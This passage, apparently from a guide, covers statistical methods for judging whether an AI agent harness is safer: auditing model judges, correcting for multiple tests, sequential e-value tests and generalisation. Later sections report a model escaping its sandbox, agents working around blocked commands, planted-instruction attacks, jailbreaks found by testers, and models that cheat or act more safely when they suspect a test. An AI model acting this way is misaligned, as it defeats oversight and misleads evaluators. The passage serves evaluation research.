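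The formula also shows that when failures are rare, a change in the false-positive rate biases the comparison much more than an equal change in sensitivity. At a failure rate of 2%, the effect is 49 times as large. If B's false-positive rate were 1% instead of 2%, with sensitivity unchanged, the bias would be −1.1 points, which is larger than the bias from the collapse in sensitivity. This could happen if B's messages about blocked commands made safe runs easier for the judge to recognise.

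Hiding from the judge which harness was used doesn't prevent this bias. Ameur and colleagues assume that the judge treats similar transcripts alike, whichever agent wrote them, and the bias arises even then because different agents write different transcripts. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't reliably fix the problem either, since it makes the judge more consistent on each transcript whether its usual verdict is right or wrong.

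The team could estimate error rates separately for each kind of transcript, but that takes many labels. In a simulation with 48 kinds, defined by length, task family and tool use, 600 labels adequately covered only 21% of the target runs. Even with 4,800 labels, the average error was 7.7 percentage points.

Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit instead. For each harness, people label a random sample of the runs, and the team sets each run's probability of selection. A statistical model predicts every run's chance of failure from the judge's verdict and features such as length. The team then averages the following quantity over all runs, with the second term only for audited ones:

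prediction + (human label − prediction) / audit probability

If the predicted chance of failure is 0.1, the audit probability is 0.12 and the reader finds a failure, that run contributes 0.1 + 0.9/0.12 = 7.6. The value is large because the run also represents similar runs that nobody read. Since the team knows the audit probabilities, the errors average out even if the judge and the predictions are poor, provided the human labels are right.

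The team audits runs in two waves. A random pilot shows where the predictions are least certain, and the second wave samples those runs more heavily. If the team wants to stop as soon as the result is clear, it needs a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid however often someone checks it. If people can't audit a group of runs that the calibration set doesn't cover, the team reports a range of possible failure rates. For example, if 5% of B's transcripts are longer than any in the calibration set, B's failure rate could lie anywhere in a range five percentage points wide, before allowing for chance.

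In a simulated comparison of four agents, the borrowed correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time. It never ranked the four correctly in 250 attempts. Random audits had a bias below 0.3 points, and their intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

Ameur and colleagues made the judge's errors depend on the transcript in this simulation, so the borrowed correction was bound to do badly. The result shows how large the problem can be but not how common it is. They have not yet tested the protocol with live judges on real agents, and they have preregistered but not run an experiment on transcript length. They cite an earlier analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful web tasks among the shortest third of transcripts and 18% to 48% among the longest third. They didn't rerun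 that analysis, which measured how well judges recognise success rather than unsafe acts.

### Reading what the judge didn't flag

A simple version of this audit is to read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the unflagged ones from each harness. Reading all the flagged transcripts removes the false positives, so the only errors left are failures the judge missed.

In the example where both harnesses fail 2% of the time, 1,200 runs of each produce about 45 flags under A, 22 of them real failures, and about 36 under B, 12 of them real. Counting only these would suggest that B had nearly halved the failures. If a team also reads 300 unflagged transcripts from each harness, it should expect to find three missed failures under B and usually one or none under A. Each missed failure it finds represents about four in the full set.

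This also gives a more precise estimate with less reading. For harness A, the standard error is about 0.46 points after reading 345 transcripts, compared with 0.94 points for the correction formula with 600 calibration labels.

The sample may well contain no missed failures, but by the rule of three, 300 clean transcripts still leave room for about 1% of unflagged transcripts to be failures. For B, that is 12 of roughly 1,160 unflagged transcripts, as many failures as the judge caught, so a clean audit can't rule out a judge that misses half of all failures. One percent is also a hundred times harness A's assumed catastrophic failure rate. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean transcripts, so for catastrophes a team needs good environment checks more than extra readers.

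The sample has to be random. Readers who pick suspicious-looking transcripts may find more failures, but they can't estimate how many the judge missed. The team can sample long transcripts at a higher rate if it weights the results to correct for this, as in stratified sampling.

Planting known failures in clean transcripts is a cheaper way to look for blind spots, but the results are easy to misread. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on which of four types of fault they contained. None of those faults changed the reply, so the judge saw the same text as in the clean runs and could not have detected them. The percentages only reflected how often it flagged clean runs. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting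 the flag rate on the original runs from the flag rate on the altered ones.

Sometimes a judge detects a failure but its label never reaches the final count. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering agent whose automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human readers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but its scoring form had no category for most of them, and the gate didn't use the judge's scores anyway. The correction formula can't recover the missed failures, because a gate that flags nothing has an estimated sensitivity and false-positive rate of zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

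### Problems that pass rates hide

Transcripts can also show that a run didn't test what it was meant to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarises a study of 6,390 transcripts, in which nine unnamed models each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. The Institute usually reports the share of attempts or tasks that a model solves, which doesn't show why it failed the others.

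In the full study, the UK AI Security Institute found that one model refused to do the task in about 30% of its attempts. These transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variations on a refusal. The model typed most of these refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The refusals were counted as failures to solve the task, so the pass rate was a poor measure of what the model could do. In a safety test, the same transcripts would have counted as safe runs.

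Other models gave up more gradually. On ten tasks that no model solved, three models used 20% to 60% of their messages to say that the task was impossible, ask for more information or give the user instructions.

To find these problems, Institute staff first read a sample of failed attempts, then compared transcript lengths and tool use, which revealed the cluster of very long refusals. They also searched for set phrases and had another model check individual messages for particular statements, which was more reliable than giving it whole transcripts. They only spot-checked that model's labels, so the error in the 20% to 60% figures is unknown. The refusals are better established because a plain text search also found them, but we can't tell from the study how many more tasks the model would have solved without them.

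The team in the running example could compare transcript lengths, refusals and tool use under A and B before labelling any transcripts. If B's transcripts are much longer, the judge may make different errors on them, so the team should plan to read more of B's unflagged runs.

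## Repeated looks, several measures and many candidate harnesses

Even a correct test on correct labels can mislead if the team runs it many times and reports only the successes. The 5% significance level applies only to one comparison, tested once.

Suppose harnesses A and B are equally safe, and a team tests the difference after each fifth of the runs, stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The five tests overlap because each includes the earlier runs, but the team still has about a 14% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist.

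Trying many candidates carries a larger risk of a false positive. If the team tests ten versions of the shell-command check, none of which has any effect, and each test is independent and run at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

If you pick the harness with the lowest measured failure rate, that rate tends to understate the harness's true failure rate, even if you run no significance test. Suppose ten harnesses have the same true failure rate, and each is measured independently with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The lowest measured rate will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 1.7 points, below the true rate. That is more than half of the three-point improvement in the running example.

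Some agents now propose changes to their own harnesses and keep any that raise their score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small models that rewrote their own system prompts, using the same 40 maths problems in every round. When one real improvement was available, 30% to 42% of the changes the agents kept did not help on 120 fresh problems. When no real improvement was available, agents still kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest agent's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested the rule on larger models and a wider range of harness changes, and found that on average 46% of the changes kept were not improvements. Both papers measured task success, not safety.

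### Fresh scenarios for the winner

To get an unbiased estimate for the winner, the team should test it again on scenarios that nobody used to choose or tune it. If the ten identical harnesses all fail 8% of the time, the winner's measured failure rate will average about 6.3% on the first set and 8% on the second. Rerunning it on the old scenarios isn't enough, because if the check's author has read the transcripts of the failures, the check may block the exact commands in those failures and little else.

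The fresh scenarios should come from new families, because a new variant of an old template probably contains the same trap. The team could instead set aside 20 of its 60 families before tuning, but the standard error of the final comparison would then rise from 1.67 points to about 2.9.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because a team that adjusts the harness after a disappointing result and tests it on the same scenarios again has started tuning to them. Gao and colleagues drew every round's test from one pool of 200 tasks and required more evidence when tasks had appeared before. In one setting, 10% of the changes accepted with this correction were not improvements, compared with 23% without it. These figures come from only five repeats, and Gao and colleagues don't have a way to work out from the data how large the correction should be.

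### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten candidates, each has to reach p ≤ 0.005, which keeps the chance of any false claim at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is less strict. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that misses its threshold. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses it for suites of agent tests. With four candidates, the results might be:

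| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | both |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | Holm only |
| 0.024 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | Holm only |
| 0.20 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | neither |

Testing with Holm never yields fewer significant differences than testing with Bonferroni, so Holm is the better default for tests. Bonferroni is still handy for confidence intervals, because the team only has to compute a 99.5% interval for each of its ten candidates.

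Neither method corrects a standard error that is too small. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good agents on tasks from 40 software repositories, with ten tasks from each. Treating the tasks as independent gave a 19% chance of wrongly finding a difference between at least one pair of agents. Using Holm's method with tests that accounted for the grouping of tasks by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

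A team that keeps changing its harness for years can't divide its error budget by the number of tests, because it doesn't know how many it will run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead gives each successive change a smaller share of one budget. If the shares started at 2.5% and halved each time, the total would never exceed 5%, but the tenth change would have to reach p ≤ 0.00005. It may be better to start a new budget for each major release and accept a 5% risk of error for each.

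The team needs to correct for multiple measures if an improvement on any one of five would let it call B safer. No correction is needed if B has to pass every test, because a harness that should fail one of the tests has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. Requiring every test to pass reduces power, however. Three independent tests with 80% power each will all succeed only 51% of the time.

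### Testing in a fixed order

Testing claims in a fixed order lets the team make several without splitting the 5%. The team ranks the claims in its plan, for example catastrophic failures, then ordinary failures, then usefulness. It tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. The team can make a false claim only if the first false claim on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

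The order suits safety because an improvement in usefulness can't make up for an unresolved question about catastrophes. But the team's 1,200 runs per harness are too few to show that catastrophes fell, so testing in the running example would stop at the first step. The team could instead base the first claim on a precursor or on targeted sampling. Otherwise, it can't call B safer overall. Moving ordinary failures to the front because they are easier to test would defeat the purpose of putting catastrophes first.

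Even if B passed the first step, testing would stop at the second, where the p-value was 0.08. The usefulness result passed on its own with a three-point margin, but under the fixed order it doesn't count as a confirmed claim. The team should still report the estimate and its interval.

### When correction hides a harm

These corrections make false claims rarer, but they also make true effects, including harms, harder to detect. Suppose B causes more credential leaks, one of ten kinds of failure that the team measures, and an ordinary two-sided test would detect the increase 80% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for the ten measures, that chance falls to about 50%. The team would then be about as likely as not to miss the increase, and could report "no significant harms after correction" even though B leaks more credentials.

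This loss can be severe. Gao and colleagues tested two rules from *SGM* (2025), which limit the chance that, over a whole series of proposals, even one accepted change isn't an improvement. In roughly 900 rounds each, the first rule accepted no changes and the second accepted three, although the other methods found real improvements in every setting. *SGM* notes that rejecting every proposal trivially avoids false acceptances.

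Gao and colleagues' own method limits the expected share of unacceptable changes among those it accepts. On average, only 2.8% of the changes it accepted were not improvements. However, they set the limit at 30% and counted a change as unacceptable only if it lowered the score by at least ten points. Those settings may be reasonable for finding useful changes, but a ten-point margin is far too loose for a harness that fails 8% of the time.

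Wrongly claiming a benefit is also worse than wrongly warning of a harm, because the team may release a harness that doesn't work, whereas a false warning only leads to some more runs. So it makes sense to correct claims of benefit strictly and leave warnings uncorrected, with a looser threshold. A one-sided test at the 10% level would detect the rise in leaks about 94% of the time.

The drawback is false alarms. With ten independent measures and no real harm, the chance of at least one warning at that level is 65%. If every warning blocked a release, the team would soon ignore them. A warning should instead trigger a second test of that measure on new scenarios.

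### Planning the looks

Group-sequential methods, which come from clinical trials, let a team check its results at planned points while keeping the overall false-positive rate at or below 5%. Pocock's *Group sequential methods in the design and analysis of clinical trials* (1977) uses the same stricter cut-off at every look. With five looks, the difference has to exceed 2.41 standard errors (a p-value of 0.016) instead of 1.96.

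O'Brien and Fleming's *A multiple testing procedure for clinical trials* (1979) sets a very strict cut-off for the first look and relaxes it at each later one. With five looks, the cut-offs are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 standard errors. Lan and DeMets's *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials* (1983) generalises the idea by using up the 5% chance of a false positive gradually as data arrive, so the team doesn't have to fix the number or timing of its looks in advance.

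To keep 80% power with five looks, the maximum sample must grow by about 23% with Pocock's cut-offs and 3% with O'Brien and Fleming's. For the three-point improvement in the running example, that raises the requirement from 147 families to about 181 with Pocock's cut-offs and 151 with O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's method is more likely to stop early when the improvement is large, but O'Brien and Fleming's seems better for a claim of safety, because the first look would cover only about 30 families, too few for a reliable standard error. Each batch should contain whole families, run under both harnesses.

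### Wald's sequential test

Wald's *Sequential tests of statistical hypotheses* (1945) describes a test that the team can check after every run. It compares two specific hypotheses by calculating how many times more probable the results so far are under one than the other. If α and β are the accepted chances of a false alarm and of missing a real change, the test stops when this ratio rises to (1 − β)/α or falls to β/(1 − α).

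Bhardwaj applies the sequential probability ratio test to an agent that should pass 90% of its runs, to test whether its pass rate has dropped to 80%. A failed run is twice as likely at the lower rate, so it doubles the likelihood ratio. A passed run multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the team declares a drop when the ratio reaches 18 and concludes there was no drop when it falls to 0.105.

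Bhardwaj calculates that a fixed test needs about 109 runs, while Wald's test needs about 52 on average if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The 34 seems to be a mistake, because the paper's own formula gives about 54. With that correction, Wald's test saves about half the runs in both cases.

### E-values

Newer methods use e-values, which are measures of evidence that are never negative and average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. If the team updates an e-value correctly as data arrive, the chance that it ever reaches 20 under the null hypothesis is at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks. *Safe Testing* (2019), an early paper on e-values, shows that this protection holds under any stopping rule. According to *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021), it holds even if the experimenters stop because they have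 run out of money.

An e-value works like a bet. Suppose the team runs A and B equally often, in random order, and starts with a total of 1. It bets a third of its current total that the next failure will come from A, so the total is multiplied by 4/3 when A fails and by 2/3 when B fails. If the harnesses are equally safe, each failure is equally likely to come from either one, and the bet is fair because the average of 4/3 and 2/3 is 1. The team claims that B is safer if the total reaches 20.

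With no failures under B, this takes 11 failures under A, because (4/3)^10 is 17.8 and (4/3)^11 is 23.7. A one-sided test of a single planned sample needs only five failures, since the chance that all five come from A is 1/32, or 3.1%, if A and B are equally likely to fail.

| Failures under B | Failures under A needed, one planned test | Failures under A needed, e-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 11 |
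| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 13 | 18 |

*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) argues that a sequential test, which can be stopped at any time, doesn't have to lose power, and the same example shows how. If the team bet its whole total each time, the total would double with every failure under A and reach 32 after five, the same number as the planned test. But a single failure under B would reduce it to zero permanently. Betting a third makes the total grow more slowly but lets it recover after a failure under B, so much of the gap between the two tests comes from keeping that ability to recover.

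The number of failures needed also depends on the true difference. If B halves the failure rate, the total reaches 20 after about 53 failures on average, roughly as many as a planned one-sided test needs for 80% power. The number varies a lot, and about one test in ten would need more than 100.

This bet treats every failure as separate evidence. With 96 failures under A and 60 under B, the total would end at about 27 and the team would claim success, repeating the mistake that gave a p-value of 0.003 earlier. For a claim about similar scenarios, the team can instead bet once per family, multiplying its total by 1 plus A's failure rate in that family minus B's failure rate. In the running example, the total is then only about 3.6 after 60 families.

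The team can still use that result, because e-values from independent tests multiply, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains. If the team then wrote new families and got an e-value of 6 from them, the combined value would be about 22, enough to claim that B is safer. With p-values, the team could extend the test this way only if it had planned to.

### Confidence sequences

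Confidence sequences, which let a team stop a transcript audit early, keep intervals valid under repeated looks, as e-values do for tests. Each is a series of intervals, one for each point in the experiment, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967, and *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) extended it to data without a known distribution. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, shows how to build a confidence sequence by computing an e-value for each possible true value and keeping the values whose e-value has never reached 20.

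In 200 simulations, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate at every look in 54% of the simulations, while a confidence sequence did so in 99.5%. At the end, the confidence sequence was wider on average than the ordinary interval. It also assumes independent tasks and an agent that doesn't change, so the team can't patch B halfway through and continue the same sequence.

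Early stopping also exaggerates the observed difference, since a test is most likely to reach its stopping threshold when chance has inflated that difference. The team should therefore report the confidence sequence along with the difference observed when the test stopped.

### Stopping early for harm

The team can run a second bet in the other direction, multiplying by 4/3 when B fails and by 2/3 when A fails. If it pauses the test when this total reaches 5, six failures under B with none under A are enough to pause it. If the harnesses are equally safe, the chance of ever pausing is at most 20%, which may be acceptable for a warning.

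The extra bet doesn't weaken any claim that B is safer, because stopping early for harm can only reduce the number of such claims. For the same reason, the team can stop and investigate after a single catastrophe, without waiting for any threshold.

### Runs saved on language models and agents

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's approach to published results for 206 models that read images and text. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took 80% fewer examples than the full benchmark. Comparing two models usually took at least 60% fewer examples when their scores differed by more than two points, but typically took the whole benchmark when they differed by less than 1.2. The paper doesn't correct for comparing many pairs. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient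 evaluation, also concludes that comparing similar models may take almost the full benchmark.

Savings vary more for agents. ZayxShawn used an e-value to decide which prompt changes to keep, which took about 18% fewer evaluations than keeping every change that raised the score (1,712 against 2,080 in one case). The e-value method kept only the one real improvement. But its 5% limit on false acceptances applies to each change separately, so they can still build up over a long series. Bhardwaj reports that Wald's test cut the number of runs by 78% across three kinds of agent task.

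*CELEUS* needed 54% to 62% fewer labelled examples than other methods to reach a chosen precision. It uses the model's answers to all the examples to select the most informative ones to label, so a harness test would need just as many runs but less transcript reading. However, Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that picking the next question at random sometimes worked better than more elaborate rules.

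All of these savings are on task performance, where every run gives information about the success rate. When failures are rare, the team still has to wait for them. If A fails catastrophically once in 10,000 runs and B never does, collecting the 11 failures needed for the e-value would take about 110,000 runs of each harness on average.

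## Whether the result holds for other models, tasks and live use

Even a sound comparison covers only one model, one set of scenarios and one test environment. In live use, people will give the agent different tasks, and some people will try to make it misbehave. The developer will also eventually replace the model.

### The same harness with different models

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared four ways of running six models on four safety benchmarks. The benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinions) and whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the equivalence margin in advance, though one model and the sycophancy questions were later additions. The main analysis covers 60,112 scored responses, from these four configurations:

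- **Direct call:** the model answers in one reply.
- **ReAct:** the model can reason and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search before it answers.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first copy may revise it.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer one part each, and a final call combines the answers.

Direct calls gave a safe response 75.9% of the time. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, which was statistically significant but within the two-point equivalence margin. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (interval 6.4 to 8.1).

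These averages hide large differences between models. The table gives changes from the direct call, in percentage points.

| Model | Critic, all benchmarks | Map-reduce, all benchmarks | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.2 | +0.8 | – |
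| Llama 4 Maverick | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus much worse and Llama much better. The two effects differ by 35.6 points, which is roughly nine standard errors with about 500 questions per model, so the difference isn't chance. The average change over the five models was only +0.4 points.

A harness can also affect models differently because they start from different failure rates. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the testing company Gray Swan put the chance of compromise by hidden instructions at 94.3% for one Nvidia model and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A check that stopped half of the successful attacks would lower the first figure by about 47 percentage points and the second by about one.

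Showing that an effect differs between models takes more data than showing the effect itself. Suppose the team in the running example repeats its test with a second model and finds a drop of 0.5 points instead of 3.0, with the same standard error of 1.67. If the two estimates are independent, the 2.5-point difference between them has a standard error of √(1.67² + 1.67²) = 2.36 points, and its interval runs from −2.2 to +7.2. The team can't tell whether B helps one model more than the other. Detecting a three-point difference between two effects takes about four times as many runs as detecting a three-point effect in one model, because each model needs twice as many. Using the same scenarios for both models may reduce the number of runs needed.

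### When the harness changes what the test measures

Part of the map-reduce result comes from the form of the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the step that splits up a question usually drops the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found options in 75 of the original questions. When the calls that answered the parts are grouped by position (first, second and so on), at most five inputs in any group included options.

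Gringras tested how much question format matters by giving five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The open-ended version raised the safety score from 94.3% to 99.2% on bias, from 79.3% to 85.0% on truthfulness and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. It lowered the general knowledge score from 85.4% to 76.2%. GPT-5.2 scored best on sycophancy in the multiple-choice version, and Opus scored best in the open-ended one. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so judge error may account for some of the differences.

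Open-ended questions raised scores on all three safety benchmarks, so these results don't directly explain why map-reduce lowered them. The final call in map-reduce still has to pick an option, but it works from answers mostly written without the options. When Gringras put the options back into every call, four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of their loss, and Llama recovered none. The fix also changed the prompts, so the study can't show what caused the rest of the loss. In a February post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras had more confidently called the harness finding "actually a format finding" and put the gap on bias at 16.2 points instead of 4.8.

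A coding agent's harness could change a test in a similar way. Suppose harness B shortens long tool results to save space, and happens to cut the instructions an attacker planted at the end of a file. The failure rate falls, but those scenarios no longer test whether the agent resists planted instructions. In live use, an attacker may put the instructions at the top of the file instead. The team should read some of the exact inputs the model receives under B to confirm that the dangerous part of each scenario is still there.

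A harness can also raise scores on one half of a benchmark and lower them on the other. The critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on bias questions where the passage didn't contain the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% where the passage did. A team that tested only the first kind of question would have recommended the critic.

Gringras's study is limited as evidence about agents because its benchmarks are proxies, in which models mostly answer questions and can't delete a file or attack a server. Even under ReAct, only about a quarter of the runs used a tool. Each model also answered each question only once per configuration, so the study doesn't measure how much results vary between identical runs.

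Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and this could have favoured Opus in ways that are hard to detect. When Opus is excluded from the results, the map-reduce effect shrinks to 5.6 points but remains significant, while the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer significant. The sizes of these effects probably won't carry over to agents that run shell commands. But if a harness can have opposite effects on two models in a task this simple, a team shouldn't assume that its result will hold for another model.

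### When live use has a different mix of tasks

The mix of scenarios can reverse a comparison, as the earlier example of routine and hostile runs showed. It could also reverse the running example's comparison of 96 and 60 failures. Suppose, again for illustration, that half the test runs are clean-up tasks, where the agent deletes many files, and half are routine edits. B's check prevents most bad deletions, but during edits it sometimes leads the agent to work around a blocked command and damage something else.

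| | Share of test | Share of live use | Failure rate under A | Failure rate under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up tasks | 50% | 10% | 12% (72 of 600) | 4% (24 of 600) |
| Routine edits | 50% | 90% | 4% (24 of 600) | 6% (36 of 600) |
| Average over the test | | | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Average over live use | | | 4.8% | 5.8% |

The last row weights each task type's result by that type's share of live use, as in stratified sampling. For A, that gives 0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 4% = 4.8%.

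B's failure rate is three points lower than A's in the test, but it would be one point higher in live use. B is safer only if clean-up tasks make up more than a fifth of live runs.

Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because it relies mostly on half the data. If each task type has 30 of the 60 families and results vary equally within both, the standard error rises from about 1.6 points for the even mix to 2.0 for the live mix. The interval for the live difference then runs from B being 3 points better to 5 points worse. So the team has shown that the test's three-point improvement doesn't apply in live use, but not that B is worse there. If the team had known the live mix beforehand, it could have written 54 families of edits and 6 of clean-up tasks and kept the standard error at 1.6 points.

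The live shares can be approximate. If the team estimates the 10% share from a random sample of 200 live runs, its standard error is about 2 percentage points. An error of that size would change the estimated difference between the harnesses by only 0.2 points.

Reweighting can't supply results for tasks that the test left out. If 5% of live runs are of a type that nobody tested, they could shift the difference by up to five points in either direction. Reweighting also assumes that a clean-up task in the test is as risky as one in live use. If live tasks run for hours and test tasks for minutes, no weighting of short runs will show what happens in long ones. After its long-running model got past the limits of its sandbox, OpenAI concluded that tests should match live use in the kinds and lengths of runs. It built new tests from those incidents and reports that doing better on them led to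 safer behaviour in production. Such tests can show whether known failures have stopped, but they overrepresent failures, so a team can't use them to estimate the live failure rate.

The harness can also change the mix of tasks. If users trust the agent more because B has a safety check, they may give it riskier tasks, and the task shares the team measured under A will be out of date.

### Attackers who adapt

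The hostile scenarios in a test are usually a fixed set of attacks, and many were written or kept because they worked against the current harness. Testing B on these attacks favours B, because nobody has yet looked for B's weaknesses, as attackers will once it is released.

Suppose 12% of a fixed set of attacks succeed under A and 4% under B. The team then gives the same testers a week to attack each harness, and the success rates rise to 15% and 13%. B's advantage has shrunk from eight points to two, and the two-point gap is the better guide to how much B will help against people trying to break it. The testers need to spend equal time on each harness, because a week on B and a day on A would make B look worse than it is.

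OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends matching the test to the attacker that the safeguard is meant to stop, and stating the budget. A weak attack supports only a claim about simple attempts, while an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the risk. OpenAI gives the example of the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5, in which expert testers found a general way past the model's safeguards, then built their own harness to apply it automatically across many requests. A test that used each attack once by hand would have underestimated the danger.

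An attack's success rate depends on how hard people try as well as on the harness, and a rare failure can quickly become common once someone shares a working method. The team should therefore report how many hours or attempts it took to find the first success under each harness, and how often that attack worked when repeated. Attacks from the same tester often rely on the same idea, so the team should group them like scenarios from one family.

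### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and developers report that such recognition is becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The shares for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. OpenAI reports more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, in a system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi).

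These figures may be too low. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 can recognise a test without showing it in what it writes. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

How often a model recognises a test doesn't show how that affects its behaviour, and cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about the effect. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that all three open models it could examine behaved more safely when they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

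OpenAI found the opposite in a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The study examined whether six models respect warnings, comparing a safety test with similar situations from anonymised logs of OpenAI's coding tool. Every model did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of live ones.

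The models' behavior seemed to depend more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed they were being tested. They respected the warning in 61% of the runs where they guessed the purpose correctly. When they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, they respected it in only 23%, perhaps because they mistook the warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen matched test and live cases only approximately. The models' guesses also weren't random, so the scenarios that prompted wrong guesses may have been harder.

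*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a follow-up to the UK AI Security Institute's hacking incident, distinguishes two effects that could explain such conflicting results. A model may act more recklessly if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nothing seems to be at stake, but more carefully if it realises that someone is testing its alignment.

A harness change can affect how often an agent recognizes that it is being tested. If recognition were equally common under A and B, it might distort both rates without changing which was lower. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a test environment to imitate the prompt, tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All the models they tested were less likely to mention being tested there than in the original environment. In a small, tentative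 experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on the task in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it.

B could produce the running example's result just by making the agent suspect a test more often. Suppose that under either harness, the agent fails in 4% of the runs where it suspects a test and 10% of the runs where it doesn't. Under A, it suspects a test in a third of runs, so the failure rate is 1/3 × 4% + 2/3 × 10% = 8%. Under B, the check's messages about blocked commands make the environment look more like a test. The agent suspects a test in five-sixths of runs, so the failure rate is 5/6 × 4% + 1/6 × 10% = 5%. If the agent never suspects a test in live use, it will fail in 10% of runs under both harnesses.

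The improvement would be real if the messages had the same effect on live users' runs. Souly and colleagues make a related distinction between suspicion of being tested that comes from the task and suspicion that comes from an unrealistic environment. A strange task may look like a test in live use too, but fake tool results exist only in the test.

The team can count how often the agent mentions being tested, in both test runs and live runs of harnesses A and B. It can also show a model pairs of transcripts, one from the test and one from live use, and ask which came from the test. When Souly and colleagues did this with ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time. But on their sabotage scenarios, models judged the test transcripts to be more test-like than transcripts from real use.

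Dropping every run in which the agent mentions a test is an unreliable correction, because the harness affects which runs remain and an agent can recognise a test without saying so. A more direct method is to suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test and see how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. That result is ambiguous, because wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse in live use. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most teams don't have.

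### Releasing B to some users first

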